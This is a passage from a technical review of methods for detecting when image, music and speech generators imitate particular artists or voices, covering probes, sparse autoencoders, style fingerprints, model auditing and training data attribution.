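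$$p(y \mid a) = \text{softmax}(Wa + b)$$

They trained the weights $W$ and constants $b$ on four-fifths of the songs and tested them on the rest, repeating this with a different fifth held out each time until every song had been tested. The probe therefore learned each artist from about 16 songs.

At the lyric encoder's output, the probe identified 34.4% of the 2,000 songs correctly, compared with 1% for guessing. A classifier that only counted words, giving more weight to unusual ones, got 8.5%, and a probe on the Qwen3 embeddings, before the encoder's layers, got 15.3%. Accuracy rose through the encoder to a peak of 36.1% at layer 5 and then levelled off.

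Genre alone can't explain this result. A similar probe identified the genre 76.4% of the time, so picking at random from the 20 artists in the identified genre would be right about 3.8% of the time. Among artists of the same genre, where guessing gives 5%, accuracy ranged from 33.8% for country to 58.5% for hip-hop. Word counts alone reached 40.3% in hip-hop, so much of that result comes from rappers' distinctive vocabularies. In the other genres, the encoder probe was more than twice as accurate as word counts.

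### Following the signal into the song

The lyrics enter the audio network through cross-attention. Probes on the information passing through it averaged 29.2%, slightly below the encoder's result, and did best on mostly the same artists.

At the start, the audio activations are noise, and a probe on them identified the artist 1% of the time, the same as guessing. Accuracy rose sharply in the first two layers tested, as cross-attention brought in the lyrics. It was lower in the second half of the network, at 10% to 14% in the last layers, and it also declined gradually over the denoising steps. The artist information may have faded, or the network may have turned it into a form that a linear probe can't read.

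To check the finished songs, the team trained the same kind of probe on embeddings from MuQ-MuLan, a model trained on music and text. The probe identified the artist for 10.9% of the generated songs and 44.9% of the original recordings. Guessing from the correct genre alone would give only 5%, so the generated songs carry some information about the artist. With embeddings from CLAP, a more general audio counterpart of CLIP, the figures were 4.3% and 22.4%.

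The table gives the MuQ-MuLan results, with 20 artists in each genre. The last column is for songs made with a caption that ACE-Step wrote from the lyrics.

| Artists compared | Original recordings | Generated from lyrics alone | Generated with automatic caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip-hop | 44.5% | 18.0% | 18.3% |
| Rock | 65.9% | 20.8% | 13.0% |
| R&B | 51.0% | 16.5% | 14.0% |
| Country | 55.8% | 14.5% | 12.8% |
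| Pop | 41.3% | 12.8% | 10.0% |
| All 100 | 44.9% | 10.9% | 10.1% |

Vohra and colleagues point out that the embedding models never receive the lyrics as text, so whatever identifies the artist must be in the sound. But the generated voice sings the lyrics, so the words could still identify the artist. Pace is another possible clue, because the team asked for 180 seconds of music every time. A long rap lyric would need a much faster delivery than a short ballad, and artists who write long lyrics might stand out for that reason alone. The 10.9% doesn't show that the songs sound like the artists, and the team didn't run a listening test.

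### What the automatic caption changes

ACE-Step includes a language model that can write a caption from the lyrics and choose a tempo and key. With this language model switched on, probe accuracy at the point where the encoders' outputs merge was 8.5%, compared with 34.4% for the lyric encoder alone. At cross-attention, accuracy fell from 29.2% to 8.9%.

Averaging may have made it look as though the caption drowned out the artist. The probe now averaged the lyric tokens with the language model's tokens, which contain much less information about the artist. The lyric encoder's output hadn't changed, and accuracy on the finished audio fell only from 10.9% to 10.1%. A detector could avoid this problem by reading the lyric tokens separately.

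The caption also made the songs more similar to the originals as compositions. The team used CLEWS, a program that recognises different versions of the same song, to search the 2,000 original recordings for the one behind each generated song. It ranked the right recording in the top ten for 5.5% of songs made with a caption and 2.2% of those made without, compared with 0.5% for guessing. In informal listening, the team found that the songs made with captions resembled the originals more in music and structure, but often had the wrong kind of voice or instruments.

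Some of these may be memorized songs. *Bob's Confetti* (2025) found that YuE, another lyrics-to-song generator, closely reproduces known songs when given their lyrics, even without a style description. Here the caption made the songs more recognisable as particular works but made most artists slightly harder to identify. A consent system for music would therefore have to check for copied songs and imitated artists separately.

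### Has the model learned the artist?

Vohra and colleagues conclude that ACE-Step acquired the artist signal in training. They also suggest that the lyric pathway can reveal which artist's work the model is imitating. They have good evidence that lyrics from different artists produce different activations, but much weaker evidence for either conclusion.

The main evidence about the effect of training is that accuracy more than doubled between the Qwen3 embeddings and the encoder's output. But averaging those embeddings discards word order. An encoder that takes context into account can pick up phrasing, rhyme and line length, so it might tell lyricists apart without having learned anything about them in particular. Comparing the encoder with a full language model never trained on music would help to separate these explanations, as would testing the same encoder with random weights, but the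 team did neither.

The probe also learned the artists' names from the team's labels. It could work just as well for someone whose songs ACE-Step had never processed, as long as their writing was consistent and distinctive. Matching painters with Stable Diffusion's activations raised the same problem.

Better records would help, but the roughly 1.8 million songs in ACE-Step's training data are undocumented. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) describes this kind of documentation as limited across the field. Vohra and colleagues chose popular older songs because ACE-Step had probably trained on them, which was reasonable but left them with no artists known to be absent from the training data. As with painters, performers who released their first songs after the model came out would make a useful comparison group.

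ACE-Step uses the lyrics, since it sings them, but it is still unclear whether the part of the activations that distinguishes one artist from another affects the music. In *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models*, Diwan, Harwath and Choi (2026) found that probes using a large set of random directions in speech generators' activations predicted properties such as pitch and loudness very well. But adding the most predictive of those directions to the activations hardly changed the speech. To test ACE-Step, researchers could remove the artist-specific direction from the lyric encoder's output, check that the model still sang the same words, and see whether the music became harder to match to the artist.

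Even if the signal passed that test, it would have limited use in enforcing consent. Neither Vohra and colleagues nor IntroStyle reports a false positive rate. A company running the generator already has the lyrics, so it can catch a pasted Bob Dylan song with a text search. The probe would be more useful for detecting new lyrics in Dylan's style, but it might also flag a songwriter who had simply grown up listening to him.

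### Genres, drums and harpsichords

Other researchers have run causal tests on music generators, but for broader properties than an artist's identity. Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, ran a generator with a prompt for, say, a male voice and saved what each cross-attention layer took from the text. They then ran it with a prompt for a female voice, but gave one layer the saved information. They measured the layer's influence as

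$$I = \frac{s_{\text{one}} - s_{\text{none}}}{s_{\text{all}} - s_{\text{none}}}$$

where $s$ is how well the audio matches "male voice" when one layer, no layer or every layer gets the saved information. A layer with a score of 1 would produce the whole change by itself.

In each model, the same few layers had most of the control over genre, instruments, tempo, mood and the singer's sex: two of 24 in an ACE-Step model, three in Stable Audio Open and seven of 64 in AudioLDM2. These layers would be a sensible place to look for an artist's style, but it would be hard to separate that style from the other attributes they control.

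Yu, Ma and Xia (2026), in *Music Circuit*, looked for five genres in YuE2, which plans a song as a written score before making the audio. About three-quarters of the effect of a genre tag arose during the planning. They could recognise the genre from the activations at every position they tested in the score, but the direction that represented it kept changing. To get one usable direction, they averaged the change in activations $\Delta a_p$ over positions $p$:

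$$\delta = \frac{\sum_p \mathrm{KL}_p\,\Delta a_p}{\sum_p \mathrm{KL}_p}$$

The weight $\mathrm{KL}_p$ measures how much the genre tag changes the model's prediction of the next token at that position, so positions where the tag has a larger effect get more weight. When the team added this direction to a small set of neurons and attention heads, with no genre in the prompt, CLAP matched 133 of 150 songs to the intended genre. It matched 113 with an ordinary genre prompt, and 34 when the team applied the same intervention to randomly chosen parts of the model.

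This is strong evidence that the model uses what the researchers found, and a similar experiment could test for an artist. Yu and colleagues mention that Jiang and colleagues had earlier extracted "composer vectors" and used them to steer a music model. These are the closest thing to an artist-specific direction, but a Chopin vector would need the same check as a Monet feature, here against other Romantic piano music.

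Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on two sizes of the generator MusicGen, using about 160,000 clips, most around ten seconds long. They kept 4,697 features across all their settings. They describe features for taiko drums, hardstyle techno, baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos, among others. Some are harder to name, such as one for assorted electronic beeps and another for a single instrument holding a single note.

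The team tested some features by steering with them, which means adding them to the activations during generation. This brought the music closer to the feature's own examples for 15% to 35% of the features tested, depending on the setting. Ten listeners then tried to match clips to a target, in a test limited to 50 features that had steered well. They chose the steered clip 66 times out of 100, and the unsteered clip and one steered in a random direction 17 times each. So the generator responds to some of these features, though probably a minority.

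Singh and colleagues don't report a feature for any particular artist, but their method would probably have missed one. They discarded every feature active in fewer than 1% of tracks, and few artists would account for that much of a varied collection. The clips also came from Creative Commons collections, where most famous artists don't release their music.

Other autoencoder studies looked for more basic properties. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (Paek, Zang and colleagues, 2025) linked features to pitch, loudness and brightness of tone. As the song generator DiffRhythm ran through 32 steps, pitch settled first, at around step 21, followed by brightness and then loudness. A detector that relied on the sound of a singer's voice might therefore not work until late in the process.

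As with images, an artist's style in music may be a combination of features rather than a single "Dolly Parton" feature. Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated feature to Orbits*, found something similar for chords in two models that analyse music but don't generate it. Twelve features, one for each pitch a major chord can start on, formed a ring, and the ring as a whole represented the concept of a major chord.

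### Where a cloned voice comes from

The music studies didn't look for individual singers' voices. There is more research on speaking voices, partly because text-to-speech programs can now copy a voice from a short recording. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this with three seconds of speech, using a model trained on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages.

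A user can supply the voice in several ways. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) describes some systems that take a recording and its transcript, then generate more speech in the same voice. Others reduce the recording to a single embedding of the voice, and others keep it as a sequence of tokens but don't need a transcript. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) explains that Qwen3-TTS can either continue from a recording or use only an embedding.

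Whether the system uses a reference recording or an embedding affects what it copies. According to the *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026), a recording carries the speaker's rhythm and intonation and the sound of the room as well as the voice. The system can instead use an embedding of 192 numbers, which scored higher for similarity to the speaker. The developers left out the reference in 10% of training examples so that the model could speak without one.

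In all these cases, the user supplies a recording or an embedding of the voice when asking for the speech. Training on thousands of speakers teaches a model how voices vary, and the reference specifies which voice to produce. A model can therefore clone someone whose voice was not in its training data, much as an image generator can imitate a reference picture. A model has memorized a voice if it can produce that voice without a reference.

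The best evidence comes from an experiment that removed speakers from the training data. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained VoiceBox, a speech generator, on about 50,000 hours of speech. They then chose ten speakers from this data, averaging about 20 minutes of speech each, and trained a new model from scratch without them. They gave both models recordings of these speakers and had them copy the voices.

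The average similarity between the copy and the real voice was 0.708 for the original model and 0.687 for the one trained without these speakers. Recordings of two different people score roughly 0.17, so removing the speakers from training closed only about 4% of the gap between a good clone and a stranger's voice. This suggests that opting out of training does almost nothing to stop voice cloning. However, the result covers just ten speakers with little recorded speech each, and removing a celebrity with thousands of hours of interviews online might have a larger effect.

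The team also says that without a reference, VoiceBox speaks in a voice that depends on the random starting noise, so new noise gives a different voice. Even if the model had memorized a training speaker's voice, an ordinary request with no reference wouldn't reliably reproduce it.

### Voices that do leave a trace

Fine-tuning can change this because it concentrates training on a few voices. In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three speech generators (CosyVoice2, F5-TTS and XTTS-v2) on two collections of British and other English speech. Using only the generators' outputs, they then tried to work out which speakers were in the fine-tuning data.

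Their method gives the model a clip of a speaker and its transcript, asks it to say the same words, and compares the result with the clip. A model should copy a voice more faithfully if it has trained on that voice. A randomly chosen speaker from the fine-tuning data scored higher than a randomly chosen speaker outside it at least 80% of the time, and almost always in the strongest settings. The team could also often tell which recordings of a speaker the model had trained on, so the model retains details of particular clips as well as the general sound of the voice.

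These traces show that the weights retain something about the speakers, but they fall short of full memorization because the test supplied a recording every time. Fine-tuning a model on one singer can make that voice the default, so users no longer need a recording. This is the vocal equivalent of the Mengert model, and the case where looking inside the model would help most.

When a user does supply a reference recording, a company can check it before generating anything. Speaker verification, which compares two voices by their embeddings, needs only that recording and a list of protected speakers. A probe deeper in the generator would mostly recover information the company already has.

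### Is there a feature for one speaker?

Diwan and colleagues came closest to answering this question. They trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen3-TTS and studied 4,096 features from one layer in detail, using speech from audiobooks, podcasts, interviews and other sources. For each feature with enough examples, the language model Gemini compared five clips that activated the feature strongly with five that didn't and described the difference. Further tests checked whether the description fitted new clips and stayed much the same when Gemini repeated the task, and 684 features passed.

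Most of the validated features seem to describe types of voice. Of the first 92 to pass validation, 72 were for groups such as male narrators, British female narrators and gravelly male voices. The others included features for accents, laughter, whispering and background conditions. The labels are only moderately reliable. Human listeners checked the labels of 50 validated features and agreed with them 64.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

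For a typical validated feature, the clips that strongly activated it came from 26 speaker labels. This may overstate the number of people, because more than half the labels in the collection came from a source where speaker numbering restarts with each batch, so one person could have several labels. The team therefore also grouped the clips by how similar the voices sounded. For 518 of the 4,096 features, the clips formed only one or two groups. These features are the best candidates for responding to a single person, but a group of similar voices can include many people. The team didn't test whether any of these features could distinguish a speaker from a sound-alike.

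Features that do affect the voice tend to be similarly broad. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, found features in CosyVoice3 that control laughter, speech rate and whether a voice sounds male or female. Turning up the laughter feature raised a classifier's laughter score from 0.015 to 0.791. They don't report a feature for any individual speaker. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for age, gender and accent in the programs that compress speech into tokens.

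As with painters, a probe that combines many activations can do better than any single feature. Most of the evidence here comes from models that process speech rather than generate it. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) found that speakers could be identified best at around layer 6. Accuracy fell sharply in deeper layers, although the speaker's sex remained easy to detect through the last layer. A detector that uses a late layer might therefore recognise that a voice is a woman's but be poor at identifying the speaker.

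The best layer for identifying a speaker depends on the model. *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 speech models and found that the larger ones recovered information about the speaker in their deep layers. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) found that the speaker became easier to identify in later layers of a model tuned to recognise speakers, but harder in one tuned to transcribe speech. Transcription depends on the words, so training a model for it does little to preserve information about who said them.

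A speech generator has to keep the speaker's identity available while it produces the voice, so it may behave more like the model tuned to recognise speakers. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (2026) offers some evidence from a voice-cloning generator. It compares a speaker's activations with an average over other speakers and finds that the difference varies with both the layer and the generation step. The paper uses this to suppress the voices of people who have opted out, but a detector could use the same comparison to choose which layers and steps to use.

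The important test would use a model fine-tuned to speak in one person's voice without a reference recording. A probe for that person would have to detect the voice across different sentences and moods, and not flag relatives, impressionists or other people who sound similar.

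## How well does fingerprinting finished works do?

Artists can fingerprint a finished picture or song without help from the company whose model they suspect. IntroStyle does this with a generator's network, but most style fingerprints come from networks that only analyse pictures. These fingerprints recognise painters' own works fairly well but do much worse on imitations, particularly when the prompt is long or names several artists.

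### Training a network to match styles

CSD is the fingerprint other researchers usually try to beat. Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) made it in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* by training CLIP further on two tasks at once. They used 511,921 pictures from the web and 3,840 tags for artists, media and movements that they found in the captions.

The first task pulls together pictures that share a tag. For pictures $i$ and $j$, $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of their embeddings, and $\hat s_{ij}$ is 1 if they share a tag and 0 if they don't:

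$$\mathcal{L} = -\hat s_{ij}\,\log\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

The sum runs over the other pictures in the same training batch, and the constant $\tau$ sets how heavily the closest ones count. The loss falls when two Monets are closer to each other than to everything else in the batch.

The second task gives the network two altered copies of one picture and trains it to produce similar embeddings for both. Researchers training a network to recognise objects usually blur the copies or change their colours, which teaches the network to ignore much of what makes up a style. Somepalli and colleagues only flipped, rotated and resized the copies.

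A user identifies a picture's style by finding the reference picture with the nearest embedding, or by comparing the picture's embedding with the average embedding of an artist's works. After looking through imitations of 96 artists, the team suggested that a similarity to this average below 0.5 means the style is absent, and one above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. These thresholds are rules of thumb, with a wide gap between them and no stated false positive rate.

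When CSD got a WikiArt artist wrong, it usually chose one from the same movement. It confused Monet with Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, for example, and Picasso with Georges Braque. Thirty untrained people were shown a picture and asked which of four others was by the same artist. They did worse than every network in the comparison except SSCD, which is designed to detect copies.

CSD was much worse at identifying the artist being imitated than the artist of a real painting. When Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated images "in the style of" a named artist, CSD's first match was right 24.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% on WikiArt. With prompts written by real users, it was right 5.7% of the time, slightly behind plain CLIP. Some of this drop is due to the generator, which sometimes leaves out the named artist's style, so there is none for CSD to detect.

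CSD's accuracy also depends on the kind of art it was trained on. *StyleDecoupler* (Jia, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) introduces a collection of 280,000 artworks with more Chinese painting, digital art and children's illustration than WikiArt has. CSD's first match was right for 37.8% of the Chinese works and 44.4% of the children's illustrations. Plain CLIP scored 52.5% and 59.4%, so the training that made CSD better on WikiArt made it worse here.

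Their own method needs no training on art. It takes a CLIP embedding $s$, which mixes style with content, and subtracts the part that points in the same direction as a content embedding $c$:

$$s_{\text{pure}} = \text{Norm}\left(s - \alpha\,\frac{s\cdot c}{|c|^2}\,c\right)$$

"Norm" rescales the result to length 1. The content embedding comes mainly from DINOv2, a network trained only on images that tends to ignore style. The factor $\alpha$ shrinks when $s$ and $c$ are similar, so the method removes less when an artist's style and subjects are hard to separate. The method scored 63.9% on the Chinese works and 67.6% on the children's illustrations, and about the same as CSD on WikiArt. The work of an illustrator like Mengert is probably closer to the newer collection than to WikiArt, so CSD's WikiArt score may be a poor guide to how well it would protect her.

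### Recognising 372 painters

Moayeri, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, judge whole sets of pictures, because comparing one pair at a time ignores that a style runs through a body of work. Their tool, ArtSavant, uses about 91,000 works by 372 artists, each with at least 100 works on WikiArt. They trained a small classifier on CLIP embeddings of 80% of the works and tested it on the rest.

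The classifier identified the right artist for 72.8% of single pictures. For 89.3% of the artists, it was right about at least half of their test pictures, which is the team's standard for a recognisable style. The higher figure therefore applies to a portfolio of 20 or more works, not to a single suspicious picture.

Most of the other artists were close to the cut-off, and many worked in a crowded genre such as Renaissance religious painting. The classifier also couldn't reliably tell Jamie Wyeth from his father, Andrew.

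*Style or Signature?* (Ashton, 2026) tested a simple search using CLIP embeddings on 320 paintings by 32 artists. It found the right painter 46.6% of the time, compared with 3.1% for guessing. Cubists were the hardest to tell apart. Nine of Arshile Gorky's ten paintings were matched to him, but when Ashton removed Gorky's other works from the search, only two of the ten were matched to Abstract Expressionists. Gorky's paintings resemble each other more than they resemble his movement. A fingerprint could probably protect a painter like Gorky without flagging many others, but one for Braque might flag Cubism in general.

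Moayeri and colleagues next had three generators, two of them versions of Stable Diffusion, imitate all 372 artists. Each prompt gave the title of a real painting and the artist's name. For an average of 20.2% of the artists, the classifier assigned at least half the imitations to the intended artist. For sixteen artists, including Van Gogh, Monet and the living painter Jacek Yerka, it assigned more than 75% correctly.

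The team concludes that simple prompts don't reproduce most artists' styles. That may be right, but the classifier was trained only on real art, so it could also have missed some good imitations. The titles could have raised the figure, since they name the artist's own subjects. With prompts such as a bottle in a forest, the figure fell to 8%.

A classifier's result is hard to explain in court, so ArtSavant also produces evidence that people can read. It uses CLIP to compare each picture with 260 terms covering aspects such as colour, brushwork and subject, and keeps any term that fits much better than the others for the same aspect. It then looks for combinations of terms, since many artists use simple colours but fewer use them in Impressionist pictures. A long enough combination may recur in only one artist's work. If it also recurs in a set of imitations, the artist can show a judge the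 terms and the pictures from both sets.

Given a set of real works, this version ranked the right artist first 61.6% of the time and in the top ten 88.4% of the time. The tags are debatable. When three people checked each of 1,000 tags, at least two rejected the tag in 17% of cases, and all three agreed only 51% of the time.

### Naming the artist in the prompt

The largest test of imitations comes from Carnegie Mellon University and Adobe. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* describes a benchmark of 1.95 million pictures, in which a method has to work out which of 110 artists the prompt named. It tests whether methods still work when four things change:

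- the artist, with 100 available for training and ten held back
- the prompt, either a short one such as "A picture of the ocean in the style of" the artist or a long one adapted from a real Midjourney user
- the generator, which is SDXL, Stable Diffusion 1.5, PixArt-Σ or Midjourney
- the number of artists in the prompt, from one to three

The researchers compared ready-made embeddings with two classifiers they trained on the generated pictures. The first, an ordinary classifier, can only name artists from its training list. The second, a prototypical network, learns to place each imitation near the average embedding of the artist's real works, so it can add a new artist using only reference pictures. They also tried two sets of attribution features, which some of the team had earlier helped develop to link generated pictures to the examples that influenced them.

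The table shows how often each method correctly identified the artist for SDXL's pictures. For the embeddings and attribution features, the references were other generated pictures.

| Method | 100 training artists, short prompts | 100 training artists, long prompts | 10 new artists, short prompts | 10 new artists, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 76.4% | 40.7% | – | – |
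| Prototypical network | 74.9% | 40.3% | 75.5% | 57.7% |
| CSD | 66.4% | 30.1% | 84.6% | 44.4% |
| CLIP | 53.4% | 22.8% | 78.5% | 35.3% |
| Attribution features (from CLIP) | 48.1% | 20.3% | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Attribution features (from DINO) | 45.1% | 21.7% | 55.8% | 30.7% |
| DINOv2 | 28.7% | 14.1% | 37.2% | 16.4% |
| Guessing | 1% | 1% | 10% | 10% |

The classifiers did best on artists they had trained on, but CSD was better on new artists when the prompt was short. CSD's lead on new artists was larger with Midjourney's pictures, where it matched 42.8% of images to the right artist out of roughly 95, compared with 16.8% for the prototypical network. Training on more prompts improved the network's results only for artists it had trained on. A registry that artists join every week would have to keep retraining the network or accept poor results for its newest members.

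CSD's accuracy also depends on using generated imitations as references. When the references were artists' real works instead, its accuracy for the 100 training artists fell from 66.4% to 31.9% on short prompts, and from 30.1% to 15.3% on long ones. Artists would normally provide real works. To get the higher accuracy, a service would first have to generate imitations of work by the artists it was protecting, and some of those artists would surely object.

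Fingerprinting also has trouble with new generators. For both CSD and the prototypical network, adding pictures from one generator didn't improve results on another. In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) found a related weakness in detectors that only distinguish AI-made art from human art. Those trained on older generators misclassified many Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium pictures as human work.

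A company enforcing refusals may care more about whether a picture imitates any artist at all. The benchmark tests a version of this, using pictures generated half from prompts that name an artist and half from prompts that don't. The best detector was right 92.5% of the time for short prompts and 70.7% for long ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Errors that common would cause many false alarms on a busy platform.

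All these scores measure whether a method can identify the artist named in the prompt, which isn't quite the same as recognising an imitation. If the other details in a long prompt weaken the artist's style, failing to name the artist may be the correct result for a consent system. The benchmark also leaves out fine-tuned models, where the imitation is likely to be stronger and the prompt may not name an artist.

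### Why several artists are harder than one

Mixing artists is common. In a sample of 10,000 Midjourney prompts, 14.7% named one artist and 10.8% named more than one.

Each artist name added to a prompt changes the picture less than the one before, so the third artist leaves only a faint trace to detect. The benchmark's tests used CLIP to compare pictures generated from the same noise and prompt but with different numbers of names. For short prompts, the average similarity was 0.571 between pictures with no name and one name, 0.711 between one and two, and 0.782 between two and three.

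In a small trial of prompts naming two artists, Somepalli and colleagues found that the style the model could imitate better usually dominated, whichever name came first. The other artist's style may be almost invisible in the result, even if that artist was named without permission.

The benchmark scores these pictures by mean average precision over the first ten artists a method suggests, so the results aren't comparable with the table above. For two familiar artists and a short prompt, the prototypical network scored 77.6% and CSD 37.9%. With three artists and a long prompt, the scores fell to 35.3% and 13.2%. The network had an advantage because it was the only method trained on mixtures. For new artists, CSD scored slightly below random guessing in three of the four tests.

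### Drawing a boundary around one artist

*StyleSentinel* (Chen, Wang and Lu) trains a separate detector for each artist that gives a yes-or-no answer about a single picture. That is enough for an artist who wants to know whether a picture imitates them, since they don't need a method that can name 100 other people.

Most artists have too few works to train a network well, so StyleSentinel generates more. One model writes a caption for each work, and another generates a new image from the caption, using the original as a style reference. Brushwork shows up in the early layers of an image network and overall atmosphere in later ones, so the detector combines features from three layers, weighting each layer according to the picture.

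Finally, it learns a centre point and pulls the artist's works towards it while pushing other art away. If $d$ is a picture's distance from the centre, the losses for one of the artist's works and for one by somebody else are

$$L_{\text{artist}} = \sqrt{d^2+1} - m \qquad L_{\text{other}} = -\log\left(1 - e^{-\beta\left(\sqrt{d^2+1}-m\right)}\right)$$

The constant $m$ sets a margin, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the detector pushes other art away. The first loss is smallest at the centre, and the second grows steeply near it. A validation set determines the radius of a sphere, and any picture inside it counts as a match. An ordinary classifier would instead have to learn a boundary against every other kind of picture.

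In a test on 1,000 imitations from fine-tuned models and 1,000 pictures in unrelated styles, StyleSentinel caught between 86% and 95% of the imitations at a false positive rate of 1%, depending on the generator, the fine-tuning method and the art collection. It did about as well on imitations from two commercial services that let users fine-tune models on their own pictures. These are the best results for any of the fingerprints, and they are for the kind of imitation that most threatens living artists.

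In practice, the artist won't know which works the imitator used. When the detector and the imitator trained on entirely different works by the same artist, the detector still caught between 79% and 86% of imitations, which suggests that it recognises more than particular pictures.

The false positive rate is less reassuring because it was measured on pictures in unrelated styles. A Monet detector that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated art might flag far more paintings by Sisley, a fellow Impressionist. Chen and colleagues don't report a test on similar artists, and a company would need one before using the detector to block pictures.

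### Matching songs and voices

Music services already use audio fingerprinting to identify recordings. A typical system maps a recording's frequencies over time, picks out the strongest peaks and stores the spacing between pairs of them. If many pairs from a new clip, even a noisy one, line up with a stored recording, the clip is probably a copy. A newly generated song in an artist's style has different peaks from the artist's recordings, so the system finds no match.

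Embeddings can compare more general qualities, but they are much less accurate. In the ACE-Step experiment, the probe on music embeddings misidentified the artist for 55.1% of the original recordings, so it is a weak basis for accusing anyone of imitation.

Voices are easier to fingerprint. Speaker verification accepts two recordings as the same person if their embeddings are similar enough. A stricter threshold wrongly accepts fewer strangers but wrongly rejects more genuine matches, so researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally likely. *ECAPA-TDNN* (Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck, 2020) reported an equal error rate of 0.87% on a standard test using celebrity interviews, and 2.12% on a harder list where both speakers in each pair had the same sex and nationality.

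Those tests used real speech, but cloned voices should often match too, since the clones in the VoiceBox experiment were much closer to the real speaker than a stranger's voice would be. Neither result gives an error rate for cloned singing over a backing track or for impressionists, though the rise from 0.87% to 2.12% suggests that sound-alikes would cause more false matches.

### Questioning a suspect model

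The methods described so far check a picture or recording. *WIP*, a short 2024 workshop paper by Du, Zhu and colleagues, instead tests a model that an artist suspects was fine-tuned on their work. Its method, StyleAuditor, only requires sending prompts to the model.

The auditor first trains a network $f$ to score the artist's works near 1 and other artists' works near −1. Generators add distortions of their own, so the auditor also has the suspect model imitate famous paintings and trains $f$ to give each imitation $x_g$ the same score as its original $x_p$:

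$$L = \left(y - f(x)\right)^2 + \left(f(x_g) - f(x_p)\right)^2$$

Here $x$ is a real artwork and $y$ is its target score. The auditor then writes a caption for each of the artist's works, adds the artist's name, and sends these prompts to the model. If the average score of the resulting pictures is above a threshold, the auditor concludes that somebody fine-tuned the model on those works.

In a trial with 30 artists and 20 works by each, StyleAuditor was more than 90% accurate, with a false positive rate below 1.3%. Thirty artists are too few to measure such a low rate precisely. The team later developed the method into ArtistAuditor, which Chen and colleagues compared with StyleSentinel. ArtistAuditor detected between 47% and 68% of imitations when judging one picture at a time, at a false positive rate of 1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ArtistAuditor because it normally averages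 over many pictures.

A careful imitator could also avoid the audit. Ren and colleagues train adapters to produce a style in response to an arbitrary trigger word and to leave the model's behavior normal without it. An auditor who typed the artist's name into such a model might see no imitation.

### Does a match show training or copying?

StyleAuditor uses the look of a model's pictures to infer whether it was trained on an artist's work, which works only if the model couldn't imitate the artist before that training. Du and colleagues tried to ensure this by collecting fresh artwork for their tests. The original Stable Diffusion would probably score high for Monet without any fine-tuning. If the original model is public, an auditor could run the same prompts through it and look for a difference.

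A missing match is just as hard to interpret. Somepalli and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could imitate the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski but version 2.1 could not. They then learned of a news report that the developers had excluded his work from the newer model's training data, and suggested that several other artists with low scores had also been removed. But version 2.1 also uses a different text encoder, so prompting with these artists' names may no longer reproduce their styles even if their pictures are still in the training data.

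There is a further objection, that resemblance doesn't prove copying because human artists resemble each other too. Moayeri and colleagues take this seriously and propose a stricter standard, "unprecedented similarity". If $A$ is the artist's work and $A'$ is the model's imitation of it, they require

$$\text{sim}(A, A') \ge \text{sim}(A, B)$$

for the works $B$ of every other artist. To test this, they found the artist whose works their classifier most often mistook for $A$, and retrained the classifier without that rival. The new classifier couldn't give the rival's name, so it had to assign the rival's works to someone else. They then compared how often it assigned the rival's works and the model's imitations to $A$.

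For the generator whose results the paper shows in detail, the rival's works reached the 50% needed for a match in only three cases. Whenever the imitations reached 50%, their percentage was higher than that of the rival's works. So the model came closer to these artists than their nearest neighbour in the collection did, which is fairly good evidence against the claim that it had only picked up a common style.

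The comparison favours the artist in two ways, though. If the imitations came from the same title prompts as in the main test, the model's pictures showed the artist's own subjects while the rivals' pictures showed different ones. The rivals also weren't trying to imitate anybody. Moayeri and colleagues mention Han van Meegeren, who forged Vermeers well enough to sell them, and a skilled forger might easily beat the model. A fairer test would give human imitators and the model the same prompts and compare how often the classifier matched their pictures to the artist.

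## Can an output be traced to an artist's works in the training data?

Training data attribution usually depends on whether the output would have been different if the model had never trained on the artist's works. A generated image of a pond might look like a Monet because the model learned from Monet, or because it learned from his followers, from posters or from photographs of ponds. Comparing the image with each of these can't settle which, so the test is to retrain the model without Monet's works and generate an image from the same starting noise and prompt.

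The comparison works because diffusion models stay consistent when their training data changes. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, deleted a random 40% of the training pictures and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still turned the same noise into very similar pictures. So if a picture changes a lot after researchers delete one artist's works, those works are probably the reason. But this consistency also suggests that most pictures don't depend on most of the training data.

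Retraining a large generator once for every artist would cost far too much, so most researchers try to estimate what retraining would show.

### Estimating the effect of removing a work

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score* (DAS), start from the difference between two noise predictions. One comes from the original model $\theta$, and the other from a model $\theta_{\setminus i}$ trained without picture $i$, with both models removing noise from the same generated picture:

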